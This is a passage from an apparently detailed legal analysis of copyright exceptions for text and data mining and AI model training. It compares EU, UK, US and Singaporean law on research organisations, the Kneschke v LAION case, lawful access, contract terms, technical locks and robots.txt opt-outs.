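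The Italian provision is awkwardly worded, because mining *through* a model most naturally means using a finished model to analyse texts, whereas training analyses texts to produce a model. Lawyers generally take the provision to cover training as well, and the reference to generative systems would be odd if the legislature had meant to exclude it. On that reading, a research group in Italy has clearer grounds for relying on the exceptions than a group in a country that just copied out the directive. But Italy can't settle the meaning of an EU definition, so if the Court of Justice held that training falls outside Article 2(2), Italian courts would have to interpret the provision accordingly.

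### Separating science from training

Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), who are among the scholars who have followed the question most closely, did not want the Court to answer it in this case. In *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, published six months before Szpunar's opinion, they found the Hungarian court's request factually unclear because it conflated chatbots, language models and search engines, and legally unclear because it mixed questions about training with questions about what a chatbot displays. They advised the Court to concentrate on the display of press articles if it accepted the case. Szpunar gave the Court similar advice.

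The European Copyright Society warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards "a licensing economy" in which mainly non-European multinationals offer AI as a service, without solving the problems of creators' consent and payment. In such an economy, companies that could afford licences would train the models, and everyone else, including independent researchers, would pay to use them. The Society also wants creators to be paid, and in its 2025 opinion it asked the European Commission to look for ways to do this.

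The European academies of sciences have tried to protect research in a different way. ALLEA (2026), a federation of 61 academies from 40 countries, published a statement in July for the EU's review of the directive. It fears that the argument over generative AI will lead legislators to narrow Article 3, and it asks them to preserve the article or, preferably, extend it to everyone who does genuine scientific research. To support this request, it insists that scientific mining is distinct from training generative models. Its examples include a medical researcher who searches thousands of papers for links between biomarkers and disease and a historian who analyses millions of digitised newspaper pages, neither of whom sets out to create a model.

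This describes most research accurately. It also makes sense as political advice, because a historian has little to gain from being associated with OpenAI's copyright disputes. ALLEA does not say that Article 3 excludes all training, and it concedes that training "may involve certain forms of TDM". But legislators who wanted to restrict AI companies could easily turn its distinction into a rule that the research exception does not cover training generative models.

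A rule against generative training would prevent the nonprofit in the two-model study from finding out whether its filter worked. The nonprofit first uses software to sort the hazardous documents in its crawl from the harmless ones, and ALLEA lists classifying documents among the ordinary scientific uses of mining. It then trains two generative models on the results, which ALLEA wants to treat separately. Finally, it compares the models to test the filter, and ALLEA's list also includes testing hypotheses. All three stages use copies of the same web pages. Under the rule, the nonprofit could still lawfully copy the pages and identify the hazardous ones, but it could not train the models it needs to measure the effect of removing them.

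ALLEA distinguishes scientific text and data mining from model training by its objective, which is to generate knowledge and not to create a new model. The nonprofit has to do both, because it trains models to measure the effect of a corpus, much as a laboratory might breed two strains of mice to measure the effect of a gene. EleutherAI's Pythia models serve the same purpose.

Legislators could instead apply a test based on the purpose of the training, which would keep the study within Article 3. But a company could then describe its own pretraining as research, often with some justification, since its staff publish scientific papers about the models it sells. The test would therefore need a way to distinguish research from product development, and Article 3 provides one by limiting who may rely on it.

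## Who counts as a researcher under the EU and UK research exceptions

The EU and the UK each have a research exception that rightholders cannot opt out of, but they differ in who can use it. Article 3 of the EU directive covers only certain kinds of organisation, while section 29A of the UK copyright act covers anyone whose purpose is non-commercial research. A team can therefore qualify under one exception but not the other.

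### The EU definition of a research organisation

Article 2(1), among the directive's *Title I General Provisions*, defines a research organisation as "a university, including its libraries, a research institute or any other entity" that meets three conditions:

- Its primary goal is to conduct scientific research, or to carry out educational activities that also involve scientific research.
- It works on a not-for-profit basis, or reinvests all its profits in its scientific research, or pursues a public interest mission that a member state recognises.
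- No company with a decisive influence over it can enjoy preferential access to the results of its research.

The preamble to the EU directive explains some of these terms. Scientific research includes both the humanities and the natural sciences. Public funding, a national law or a public contract can show that a state recognises an organisation's mission. A company has decisive influence if it can control the organisation "because of structural situations", for example as a shareholder or member.

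An organisation fails the third condition only if the company that controls it can also get preferential access. The directive requires that such a company *cannot* enjoy preferential access, and the preamble excludes organisations where its control "could result in" such access. An organisation that a company controls therefore probably can't defend itself by showing that the company has never used its control to get that access.

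An organisation that meets the definition can rely on Article 3 only when it copies for scientific research. A university that mines newspapers to plan an advertising campaign is still a research organisation, but it needs another legal basis for that copying.

*What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters* (Quintais, 2025) calls the definition complex and warns that member states may implement it differently. Quintais wants it to have a single meaning throughout the EU, which the Court of Justice may eventually have to settle. The directive creates no register of research organisations, so a nonprofit may not know for certain whether it qualifies until somebody sues it.

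### The UK test of non-commercial purpose

Section 29A of the UK's *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". The copy must include an acknowledgement of the source unless this is impossible for practical or other reasons. A team with millions of web pages could plausibly argue that acknowledging every source is impossible.

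The section does not explain what makes a purpose non-commercial. The Intellectual Property Office's official guidance, *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), repeats the requirement without working through difficult cases. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* advises the university's researchers that the exception excludes any "directly or indirectly profit-making purpose". The statute does not contain the word "indirectly", but a cautious university can easily infer it from the word "sole".

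Anyone who makes a copy under section 29A and later uses it for another purpose without the copyright owner's permission infringes copyright. For example, a doctoral student could not build a corpus for a thesis and then train a start-up's product on it without that permission.

Section 29A dates from 2014, and it is uncertain how it applies to language models. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, told the government that the exception could cover some AI training but not the whole life cycle of a model.

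In December 2024 the UK government proposed going much further, with a general exception with an opt-out, like the EU's Article 4. According to its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, only 3% of respondents to the consultation supported this, while 81% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. The government said in the report that the proposal was "no longer the government's preferred way forward".

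The UK government did not propose to change section 29A. Some rightholders had asked for a narrower exception, and libraries had asked for a broader one that would suit partnerships between universities and companies. The government thought narrowing the exception could harm researchers who use it for work unrelated to AI.

The UK government is gathering evidence on other options, including a new exception for science and research. This might allow people to copy works to develop a model as an analytical tool, but under the government's outline, it could not be used to train general-purpose models. The exception could help a hospital that fine-tunes an existing model on medical papers. It would probably not help the nonprofit in the two-model study, which trains general-purpose language models, though only for a single experiment. The nonprofit would still have to rely on the older rule,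 Section 29A, which has no such restriction.

On 13 October 2026 Caroline Dinenage, chair of the parliamentary committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister that the government had not yet said what regulatory action it intended to take. In the letter, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), she also asked which minister was now responsible for the subject.

### Applying the two tests

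A university laboratory qualifies most easily under EU law because the definition of a research organisation names universities. The preamble extends the exception to people attached to the organisation, so individual staff don't have to qualify separately. UK law gives universities no special status. A laboratory cannot use section 29A to build a product commissioned by a company, although the same staff could use it for their own non-commercial research.

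Under the EU definition, a safety nonprofit of any legal form counts as "any other entity" if research is its primary goal. That requirement could exclude an organisation that mainly campaigns or advises governments and occasionally trains a model. Under the UK's section 29A, an organisation's main activity doesn't matter, so a campaigning charity could qualify when it carries out a genuine research project.

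Unlike a university, an unaffiliated individual who trains small models at home is not an organisation and usually cannot use Article 3. Member states can be more generous, because the directive leaves the EU's older, optional research exceptions in place. Germany's research exception also covers individual researchers with no commercial purpose. Elsewhere in the EU, an independent researcher may have to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs. In the UK, an independent researcher can use section 29A on the same terms as a professor.

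Funding from an AI company does not disqualify a nonprofit under the EU definition. A nonprofit still qualifies if a company donates computing time but has no seat on the board and sees the results when everyone else does, because the company has neither control nor preferential access. The nonprofit would not qualify if the company appointed most of the board and received the results six months early.

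It is less clear whether the nonprofit qualifies under EU law if the company provides 90% of its budget and gets the results early but has no formal power over it. The company clearly has preferential access, and the nonprofit might have to close without its money. But the preamble's examples of control are shareholding and membership, which suggests that financial dependence alone may not be enough to count as control. The nonprofit can avoid the question by stating in the funding agreement that the company will receive nothing before publication. In the UK, the decisive question would be whether the research served the funder's business. If a company paid for a filtering study because it wanted to use the filter in its next product, rather than out of general concern about safety, it would be harder to show that the research had only a non-commercial purpose.

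The preamble to the directive allows research organisations to work in public-private partnerships and to rely on their private partners to carry out the mining, including with the partners' technology. A university could therefore have a company run the crawler for a joint research project. But the exception covers only research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, so the company would need a different legal basis for any copies it made for its own products. UK law has no equivalent provision. If the company joins the project to improve a product, it is hard to argue that the copying had only a non-commercial purpose.

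The last difficult case is a team that publishes its weights under a licence that allows commercial use, as most open-source licences do. The EU definition does not refer to what others later do with an organisation's results. Under section 29A, a court would have to decide the team's purpose in making the copies. A permissive licence does not prove that the purpose was commercial, since a team may choose one so that other researchers can use the model without legal advice. A plaintiff could still cite the licence as evidence, especially if the team had promised its funders that businesses would adopt the model. A non-commercial licence would be safer but would keep out companies' own safety researchers.

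### Kneschke v LAION

German courts have considered whether commercial use by outsiders matters under Article 3. LAION is a German nonprofit association that publishes a free dataset for training image generators. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* gives its size as more than 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The dataset is a kind of table containing links to images on the public web and descriptions of them, so anyone who wants the images has to download them from the original sites.

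LAION had to download images to check that they matched their descriptions. One was a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION took from the website of a stock photo agency. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading. Kneschke sued to stop LAION from copying the photograph.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim against LAION on 27 September 2024 under Germany's version of Article 3. As Quintais recounts, the court treated creating the dataset as scientific research and gave decisive weight to LAION's non-commercial character. Companies could train their own models on the dataset, but this didn't make LAION's work commercial. Some LAION members also did paid work for such companies, but the court did not treat this as a reason to attribute the companies' activities to LAION. According to *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), a note on the judgment in a Dutch copyright journal, the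 court also found that the copying passed the three-step test.

Kneschke appealed. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to hear landmark AI training copyright case* reports that the higher court agreed LAION had reproduced the photograph, even though it had downloaded only a preview image. But the court rejected the appeal on 10 December 2025 for two independent reasons. The first was that the general TDM exception applied, because the agency had not expressed its objection in machine-readable form. The lower court had left that question open.

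The court's second reason was that creating the dataset counted as scientific research. According to its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), this was a methodical and verifiable procedure aimed at gaining knowledge later, which the court classed as applied research. Commercial providers could use the dataset too, but this made no difference because no private company had a decisive influence on LAION.

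Under this reasoning, an organisation can be doing research when it builds a resource that others will use to make discoveries. That would help a nonprofit that only assembles corpora. The organisation in the two-model study has a stronger argument because it plans to run the experiment itself, but the ruling does not settle the legality of the whole study. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* notes that the ruling leaves open whether training itself is permitted, despite the title of the law firm Bird & Bird's account, *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

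The judgment is not final. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). Six days later, Preiss (2026) wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the court was poised to refer the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union, with research exemptions among the issues. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the Federal Court's decision.

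A referral could produce an EU-wide definition of scientific research, but it would probably prolong the case. The German court could also decide the case on the general exception alone. LAION would still win if its reading of the opt-out rule prevailed, but other research organisations would then have only the Hamburg courts' view of Article 3 to rely on.

### The data laundering objection

One objection to the Hamburg rulings is that they allow what critics call data laundering. A nonprofit collects copyrighted works under a research exception and publishes what it makes from them. A company then profits from the result without meeting the conditions that would have applied if it had collected the works itself.

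Large companies' use of research bodies' output is most troubling where rightholders have opted out, because the companies might benefit indirectly from pages they had no right to copy. It also weakens the reason that the preamble to the European Union's directive gives for denying rightholders compensation, which is that an exception limited to research bodies should cause them only minimal harm.

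A nonprofit's right to copy does not pass to whoever receives its data, which weakens the objection for datasets. A company that uses LAION's table has to download the images itself and needs its own legal basis for those copies. In the EU this will usually be Article 4, which lets rightsholders opt out. The UK's Section 29A is stricter and forbids researchers from transferring their copies to anyone else without the copyright owner's authorisation.

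Model weights are a harder case because they may not contain copies of the training texts. If they don't, a company can download the model and sell access to it without copying anything protected, so it needs no exception, even if the nonprofit trained the model on pages whose owners had opted out. RELX, a large publisher of scientific journals, asked the UK government to make clearer in official guidance that anyone commercialising a model trained under section 29A would first need licences from the copyright owners. The section supports RELX's position only in part, because it restricts later uses of "the copy", and a model may not be a copy.

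The EU's rule on decisive influence prevents the most obvious abuse, in which a company sets up a nonprofit to gather data and keeps the results to itself. But a company with enough computing power can profit from a public release without preferential access, because few others who download the data can afford the computing power to do as much with it.

A stricter exception that left out any research with commercial uses would exclude much of medicine and engineering, because companies read scientific papers and use what they learn. It would also give researchers a reason to keep their models private, so other researchers could not check or reuse them.

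Wolters Kluwer's *Article 3*, a blog post on publicly funded AI, argues that the research exception already covers research organisations that train models and release the weights under an open-source licence. On this view, the organisations must not commercialise the models themselves, and the models must not contain the works. The post proposes to handle payment by collecting money when companies deploy AI systems commercially, rather than by restricting research. CREATe made a similar suggestion to the UK government, with freedom for research and development and a duty to obtain licences on entering the market.

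This is a better answer to data laundering than a narrow definition of research, because the company would have to pay whether it trained the model itself or downloaded it from a university. But it depends on a payment scheme that neither the EU nor the UK has adopted. Until one exists, creators have reason to complain that the research exception lets companies benefit from their work without paying for it.

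### Why research bodies follow the stricter rule

European teams that build open models have often declined to make full use of the research exception, even where they seem entitled to it. Drabczyk and Tarkowski investigated why in *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (June 2026), which draws on eight in-depth interviews with people who lead such teams or handle their legal or data questions. Drabczyk works for Centrum Cyfrowe, a Polish foundation, and Tarkowski for Open Future, a European think tank.

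The interviews covered seven initiatives. Two, the French company Pleias and the Dutch project GPT-NL, avoid needing the exceptions by using openly licensed text or text they have negotiated to use. The other five rely on the exceptions for at least some of their material. One of these is an unnamed repository of publications on climate change, and the other four build language models.

| Project | Who runs it | Planned release | Exception relied on, according to the project's description |
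|---|---|---|---|
| PLLuM | Polish public research institutions, commissioned by the Ministry of Digital Affairs | Open source, for business as well as research and government | General exception, Article 4 |
| SOOFI | A German consortium led by an AI industry association | Open source, probably under a licence that permits commercial use | Research exception at first, later the general one |
| GAMS | A Slovenian initiative | All components under an open-source licence | Research exception, Article 3 |
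| OpenEuroLLM | A European consortium | Everything open, with commercial use a condition of its funding | Research exception, but the project tries to leave out text whose owners have opted out |

PLLuM could have used Article 3, since all its partners are research institutions, but it chose Article 4 because it also intended the model for commercial use. SOOFI changed its legal basis because it was unsure whether the research exception covered a model that companies would be free to use. GAMS also promises an open-source release, yet it uses the research exception for its web text. These choices seem to reflect different tolerances for legal risk more than any clear difference in the law.

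The climate repository's partners believe they qualify for Article 3 but respect opt-outs anyway, partly for the sake of their reputation. They also fear that if someone later decided they did not qualify, they would have to reconsider the whole project.

Drabczyk and Tarkowski's summary of these choices is difficult to reconcile with their own project descriptions. They write that all but one of the projects that train on copyrighted text under the exceptions have chosen Article 4, but they describe GAMS, OpenEuroLLM and the climate repository as relying on Article 3. They also quote an unnamed interviewee whose project "falls under Article 4" because the EU's Digital Europe programme requires commercially usable results. Elsewhere they say that OpenEuroLLM is subject to this requirement, yet they describe it as assuming that Article 3 covers its training.

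The accounts fit together better if "relying on Article 4" means respecting opt-outs. OpenEuroLLM may believe it has the wider right but choose not to use it. The same interviewee says the academic partners technically come under Article 3, while the project follows Article 4's requirements. GAMS would then be the only exception. Drabczyk and Tarkowski partly support this reading, because they acknowledge it is unclear how far the projects follow either article on matters other than opt-outs, such as keeping data.

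Their statement that research institutions entitled to Article 3 run all the projects is also doubtful. Pleias is a company, and an industry association leads SOOFI. The universities in a consortium like SOOFI may qualify as research organisations, but that doesn't make the consortium itself one.

The study is therefore better evidence of how cautious these teams are than of what legal basis they would claim in court. It is also small, and its projects were chosen deliberately, not at random. It aims to help defend and possibly strengthen Article 3, which is a reason to emphasise the difficulties. Even so, PLLuM and SOOFI are concrete examples of teams that accepted a restriction because they intended to share their models widely.

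The Hamburg rulings suggest that this caution may go too far. Both courts held that commercial use by outsiders did not stop LAION's work from being research. But no ministry had asked LAION to build its dataset for a model that businesses could use. One interviewee argued that being a scientific institution was not enough "because purpose matters", and Article 3 requires a research purpose. A court could find that a research institute had acted partly as a software supplier.

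In Quintais's view, organisations that qualify for Article 3 of the Copyright Directive are largely exempt from the EU AI Act's duty to adopt a policy on respecting opt-outs. They may lose that exemption if a model built for science later enters the market, and Quintais expects such models to be assessed case by case. Under the Act, even a free release can count as making a model available on the market if it happens in the course of a commercial activity.

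The nonprofit in the two-model study has a stronger claim to a research purpose than PLLuM, because it trains its models to answer a scientific question and publishes them so that others can check the answer. If its lawyers still advised it to respect opt-outs, it could keep the comparison fair by removing the same pages from both corpora. But if many of the documents on the hazardous subject came from publishers who had opted out, even the unfiltered model would learn little about it, and there would be much less difference between the two models to measure.

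## Lawful access, contract terms and technical locks

The nonprofit in the two-model study could qualify as a research organisation and still be unable to get the text it needs. The EU, UK and Singaporean exceptions all require lawful access, so the person copying a work must already be entitled to read it. Even then, a contract may forbid mining, or a website may block crawlers.

### Four sources compared

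The EU directive does not define lawful access. Besides subscriptions and free online content, its preamble mentions open access policies and "other lawful means".

The person who posted text on an open web page may have had no right to do so. A crawl of millions of sites will pick up scanned textbook chapters and newspaper articles pasted into forums. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), the Court of Justice has treated the unlawfulness of the source as decisive under older copyright exceptions, whatever the user knew. If the same rule applied to mining, no large crawl could be entirely lawful, because nobody can check who authorised each page.

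*Mine your own business*, a policy study by de Bruijn, Borchardt and colleagues (2025), proposes a more workable test, under which research bodies could mine free online content unless it was obviously illegal. Szpunar similarly takes the view that developers may not use obviously illegal sources, but neither the study nor his opinion binds a court.

A university's researchers have lawful access to pages covered by its subscription. An independent nonprofit would need its own subscription, and the directive neither requires publishers to sell it one nor limits the price. Publishers could also charge more for subscriptions because mining makes them more valuable. De Bruijn and colleagues point out that this would favour well-funded institutions. Margoni and Kretschmer warn that the price and accessibility of material could lead to biased AI systems.

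A library can use Article 3 to mine its own digitised collection for scientific research, but it is unclear whether outside researchers can do the same. The National Library of the Netherlands told de Bruijn and colleagues that it did not know whether the right to read something on its premises included the right to mine it. It was also unsure whether researchers could invoke the exception against a library that holds material under someone else's licence. It avoided these questions for one set of digitised newspapers by reaching agreements with the rightholders, and it now offers the set freely.

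Copies from a pirate library fail even the lenient test for lawful access. A team that downloaded articles from a pirate site would probably not be helped by a subscription to the same journals, because under the European rulings the source of the copy matters. The user's knowledge matters more under Singapore's Copyright Act 2021, where someone who copies from a flagrantly infringing site can rely on the exception only if they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that the site was flagrantly infringing. US courts instead consider pirated books under fair use.

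### What Dutch institutions find unclear

De Bruijn and colleagues wrote their study at a student-run policy lab at the University of Amsterdam, in a project with the Internet Archive, a digital library. They collected interviews and questionnaire responses from the Dutch national library, several universities, the publisher Elsevier, a Dutch media federation and copyright policy experts.

Nobody objected in principle to an exception for research, but the media federation wanted rightholders to be able to opt out of Article 3. The universities and libraries opposed this opt-out. Publishers wanted to know how to tell whether someone claiming the exception was a research organisation.

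Universities and libraries were most uncertain about lawful access. They did not know whether a publisher could limit mining, or charge extra for it, once they had paid to read the material. They also struggled to tell which mining falls under Article 3 and which under Article 4. The national library said the researchers who wanted to mine its datasets were generally unfamiliar with the exception written for them. Paul Keller, one of the experts, said the exception had not yet enabled research that was previously impossible, and that its main benefit was protecting universities from unfair licensing.

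The sample is small and mostly Dutch, so it cannot show how common these problems are across Europe. But if universities and a national library are unsure what they are allowed to do, a small nonprofit is unlikely to find the rules clearer.

ILP Lab's summary, *Strengthening research TDM for the AI-era*, attributes the exception's limitations mainly to legal uncertainty and inconsistent practice, not to its design. Szkalej (2025), in *The Paradox of Lawful Text and Data Mining*, is more critical of the design, arguing that the lawful access requirement may restrict research or even make the exception inoperable. Szkalej's criticism matters more for a nonprofit without subscriptions, because even if a clearer definition of lawful access let it know which journals it may not mine, it would still lack access to them.

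### When a contract forbids mining

Article 7 of the EU directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they forbid mining that the research exception in Article 3 allows. It does not protect the general exception in Article 4, so a company that signs a subscription with a no-mining clause has to obey the clause. The nonprofit could ignore the same clause only if it qualified under Article 3.

This protection applies throughout the EU under Article 7, and section 29A of the UK act makes a term unenforceable if it purports to prevent copying that the section permits. Wyber (2026), in *Choose Europe… or Are Research & Science Better Supported by Copyright Laws*, is therefore wrong about research mining when he compares Europe with Singapore, where institutions can disregard terms that take away their rights under copyright exceptions, and writes that in Europe "there is no such protection".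 Elsewhere on the same page, Wyber says that publishers' attempts to block non-commercial mining are "against EU law". The complaint is fairer for Article 4 and the EU's older, optional exception for research, neither of which the directive protects in this way.

Singapore offers wider protection. Its act voids any term that excludes or restricts its exception for computational data analysis, and both companies and universities can use that exception. US law has no equivalent of Article 7. Authors Alliance's *Text and Data Mining under U.S. Copyright Law* (2024) lists licence terms that override permission to mine among the problems American researchers face.

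Publishers' contracts often restrict mining even where the restriction has no legal force. A 2024 study by Ana Lazarova, cited by De Bruijn and colleagues, examined 100 contracts and found that only nine permitted mining. The other 91 were unclear, restrictive or openly prohibitive. One contract banned text and data mining by name, along with the activities it involves, such as using a program to download an article or search the licensed material continuously.

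The University of Amsterdam said publishers often refuse requests to mine when the contract does not explicitly allow it. Some publishers also require researchers to delete the raw data when a project ends, although Article 3 lets research organisations keep copies to verify their results. Article 7 should make this demand unenforceable.

These terms still influence what researchers do. A university that ignores one risks a dispute with a supplier whose journals its staff need. Libraries say publishers may threaten to end negotiations when asked to permit mining, according to a report by the campaign group COMMUNIA that de Bruijn and colleagues cite. Some restrictions exist because publishers do not know the law, especially those in standard contracts from publishers outside Europe. Experts at TIB, a German science library, found rightholders generally willing to comply once they understood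 it.

*Beyond the Exception* (Ong, 2025) drew on two interviews each in the US, the UK and Singapore and found that legal permission alone did not give researchers usable access. Licences, the design of publishers' platforms and technical locks also affected access, even in Singapore, where the statute is generous.

### Locked files and blocked crawlers

A researcher can disregard an unenforceable contract term but may still be unable to read an encrypted file. EU law forbids circumventing technological protection measures, which are technical locks that effectively control the use of a work. De Bruijn and colleagues think a paywall would probably count as one. They think robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid, would not, because a crawler can ignore it. Whether the file works as a legal opt-out is a separate question.

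The security measures that Article 3 allows must go no further than necessary, but some publishers limit how much a subscriber can download. In one example from the Dutch study, the limit was 100 articles a day. At that rate, downloading a million articles would take more than 27 years. A publisher may need to stop a crawler from overloading its servers, but it is hard to see why that would require such a low limit.

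Many websites leave their pages unlocked but refuse requests from crawlers they detect. Unlike an opt-out, a block keeps researchers from getting the page whichever exception they rely on, because an exception protects them from infringement claims but does not oblige a site to serve its pages. A site that wants to block AI companies may also block universities, because its filter treats all unfamiliar crawlers alike. Researchers could disguise their crawler as an ordinary browser, but a court might regard that as circumventing a technical lock.

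EARE, an alliance of library associations, software companies and others, wants no restrictions on crawling publicly accessible data. That would help researchers, but website owners would have to pay to serve every crawler, including those of large AI companies. Microsoft, which convened the alliance in 2017, also has a commercial interest in the result.

EU law does not let researchers break a lock themselves, even to use a copyright exception. If rightholders do not voluntarily give researchers a way to use the exception, member states must make them provide one. Researchers can complain to a court or a public authority, depending on the country. According to Wyber, few do, because the process is cumbersome, and even fewer get a result. Most find it easier to study a smaller corpus. EARE cites Slovenia as a better model because its law gives rightholders 72 hours to remove a lock, and asks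 for the same deadline across the EU.

The UK procedure is weaker because researchers can complain to a government minister, but not about works supplied online on agreed contract terms, which is how publishers sell most electronic journals. Publishers can therefore use technical locks to block mining even where a contract term forbidding it would be unenforceable.

Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a position paper for a European Commission consultation, proposes a broader research exception that would be mandatory throughout the EU and that neither contracts nor technical locks could override.

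### The American exemptions

In the United States, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing locks that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can adopt temporary exemptions on the Copyright Office's recommendation. Two exemptions cover text and data mining, one for electronically distributed literary works and the other for films. Unlike the European procedure, they let researchers break the locks themselves without asking anyone first.

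Few people can use these exemptions. Authors Alliance and Library Copyright Alliance's *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026) quotes the main condition, which is that the researcher must be affiliated with a nonprofit institution of higher education, or be a student or staff member working at such a researcher's direction. The purpose must be scholarly research and teaching. An independent safety nonprofit does not qualify, even if its work is academic. Researchers must also have obtained their copies legally and must keep the corpus secure. The exemption removes only the ban on breaking locks, so the copying itself must still qualify as fair use.

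The exemptions also limit who can see the corpus. Before 2024, a university could open it to outsiders only if they were working on the same project. Authors Alliance's *The DMCA 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that researchers at other nonprofit universities may now use the corpus for new projects, even if their own institutions do not own the works. They must log in through a secure connection, and the university that built the corpus may not send them a copy. Researchers can publish their findings, but outsiders who want to check them must use the original university's system, and groups outside higher education cannot get that access.

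In 2024 the Copyright Office accepted that researchers could use AI tools to mine a corpus, but Authors Alliance notes that it did not address compiling a corpus to train generative models. The Office may since have gone further. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed 2026), an investment newsletter, quotes an October 2026 notice in which the Office tells a publishers' association that the exemption permits breaking locks to compile AI training sets. This would help university researchers who want to train models, but it would not settle whether they could publish the weights.

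In the 2024 rulemaking, the Copyright Office also considered an exemption for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy, such as tests of their bias or safeguards. The exemption would have helped safety researchers outside universities, but the Office refused it, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports. Supporters had argued that account requirements, rate limits and the models' own safeguards were locks covered by section 1201. According to Authors Alliance, the Office thought the obstacles arose instead because researchers were using services that other companies controlled.

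This reasoning is persuasive because an exemption from section 1201 would not make a company reopen an account it had closed. The refusal does not make such research illegal. The Librarian agreed with the Office that AI security and trustworthiness deserved wider attention from Congress and regulators, since a procedure about copyright locks was a poor way to address those issues.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next rulemaking and intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Renewal would extend both mining exemptions to October 2030. The Office has also grouped the requests that need full consideration into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026. Gayed names several of these classes, including captioning, smart televisions and video games, but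 mentions none for AI safety research.

### What remains of the corpus

These limits leave the two-model study with mostly the open web, minus the sites that block the nonprofit's crawler. Using an existing archive such as Common Crawl would spare the team its own crawl, but the archive will also lack sites that blocked its crawler. The nonprofit could add library material where rightholders agree, and journals if it can pay for them.

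A partnership with an American university might provide more. The university's researchers could break the locks on e-books they had lawfully obtained and use the text for a scholarly study. But they could not pass that text to the nonprofit or publish it in the study's corpus.

The missing journals matter because they probably contain some of the most detailed writing on a hazardous scientific subject. Open access reduces this loss, and De Bruijn and colleagues cite figures showing that the open access share of EU publications rose from 56.8% in 2010 to 77.7% in 2022. For articles that are not open access, a large AI company can pay publishers for text that the nonprofit cannot afford. The company's models might then learn hazardous details that were absent even from the nonprofit's unfiltered training data, so the study could underestimate how much filtering would change the company's models.

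## How opt-outs shrink and complicate the corpus

Teams that rely on Article 4, and research bodies that choose to respect opt-outs, must leave out every page whose owner has validly objected. How much text they lose depends mainly on the form an objection must take, because far more web text is covered by terms of use that restrict crawling than by restrictions that software can easily check.

### What makes an opt-out valid

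Under Article 4(3), rightholders who want to opt out must reserve the use of their works expressly and in an appropriate manner, so silence does not count as an opt-out. For content that is publicly available online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. The second example causes difficulty because terms and conditions are usually prose written for people.

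In the LAION case, the Hamburg appeal court considered a prose notice on a stock photo agency's website that prohibited automated downloading. According to Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026), the court held that an agency with only a simple licence can opt out if the author agrees, and that a notice need not mention text and data mining as long as its meaning covers it.

The agency's notice still failed because of its form. The court considered a notice machine-readable if a machine could both perceive and interpret it, and the photographer had not shown that software could do this with ordinary language in 2021, when LAION made its copy. LAION's software could match pictures to written descriptions, but Heise's *AI Training* reports that the judges did not think this proved a program could evaluate extensive terms of use.

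A current language model can read a page of terms and usually tell whether it forbids mining, so a notice that was not a valid opt-out in 2021 might be valid against a crawl in 2026. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar accepts robots.txt files as a valid way to opt out, and thinks that terms of use may be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them.

Both approaches depend on what machines can do, but Szpunar's leaves open which machines a court should consider. A large company can attach a language model to its crawler, while a research group may run a simple program that only saves pages. If courts took the best available technology as the standard, the group would have to find and interpret the terms of every site it used. Most prose notices would still not be valid opt-outs if the standard were ordinary crawlers.

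### robots.txt

Websites have used robots.txt files since the 1990s to keep crawlers from overloading their servers or visiting useless pages. A site owner puts the file at the root of the site. Each group of rules begins with the name of a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, and lists the parts of the site the crawler should avoid. An asterisk in place of a name applies the rules to every crawler that has no rules of its own.

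The rules apply to web addresses, not to works. A journalist whose article appears on someone else's site cannot edit that site's file, and a copy elsewhere may have no restriction. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages, to remove pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers, including the New York Times. The share of documents that had a run of 50 words in common with a New York Times article fell from 0.354% to 0.267%. The remaining matches were often there because other sites had republished the text.

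The filter can also remove text that its owner is happy to share. BioMed Central's domain was one of the most heavily filtered, although it publishes its research articles under open licences. A site may block crawlers to save bandwidth, and the reason does not appear in its robots.txt file.

Opt-outs that name particular crawlers are also hard to interpret. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the robots.txt files of the 50 domains most common in a sample of image-text training data. Files covering 90% of the images restricted some crawlers, but files covering only 0.6% blocked all of them. Few files would name a nonprofit's new crawler, so on a literal reading the nonprofit could copy a site that had blocked every well-known AI company. A court might instead conclude that such a site had objected to AI training in general. Fan and colleagues cautiously checked for eleven named crawlers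 as well as the asterisk.

The files also change. Common Crawl follows the rules in force when it visits a page, so its older archives contain pages from sites that have since opted out. The directive does not specify whether a later objection affects existing copies. But a team that downloads an old archive today makes a new copy, so it has reason to check the current file.

*terms.txt*, a proposal for a different kind of file, identifies the underlying problem, which is that people now expect robots.txt, "a preference signal", to function as a licensing system.

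### The search for a common signal

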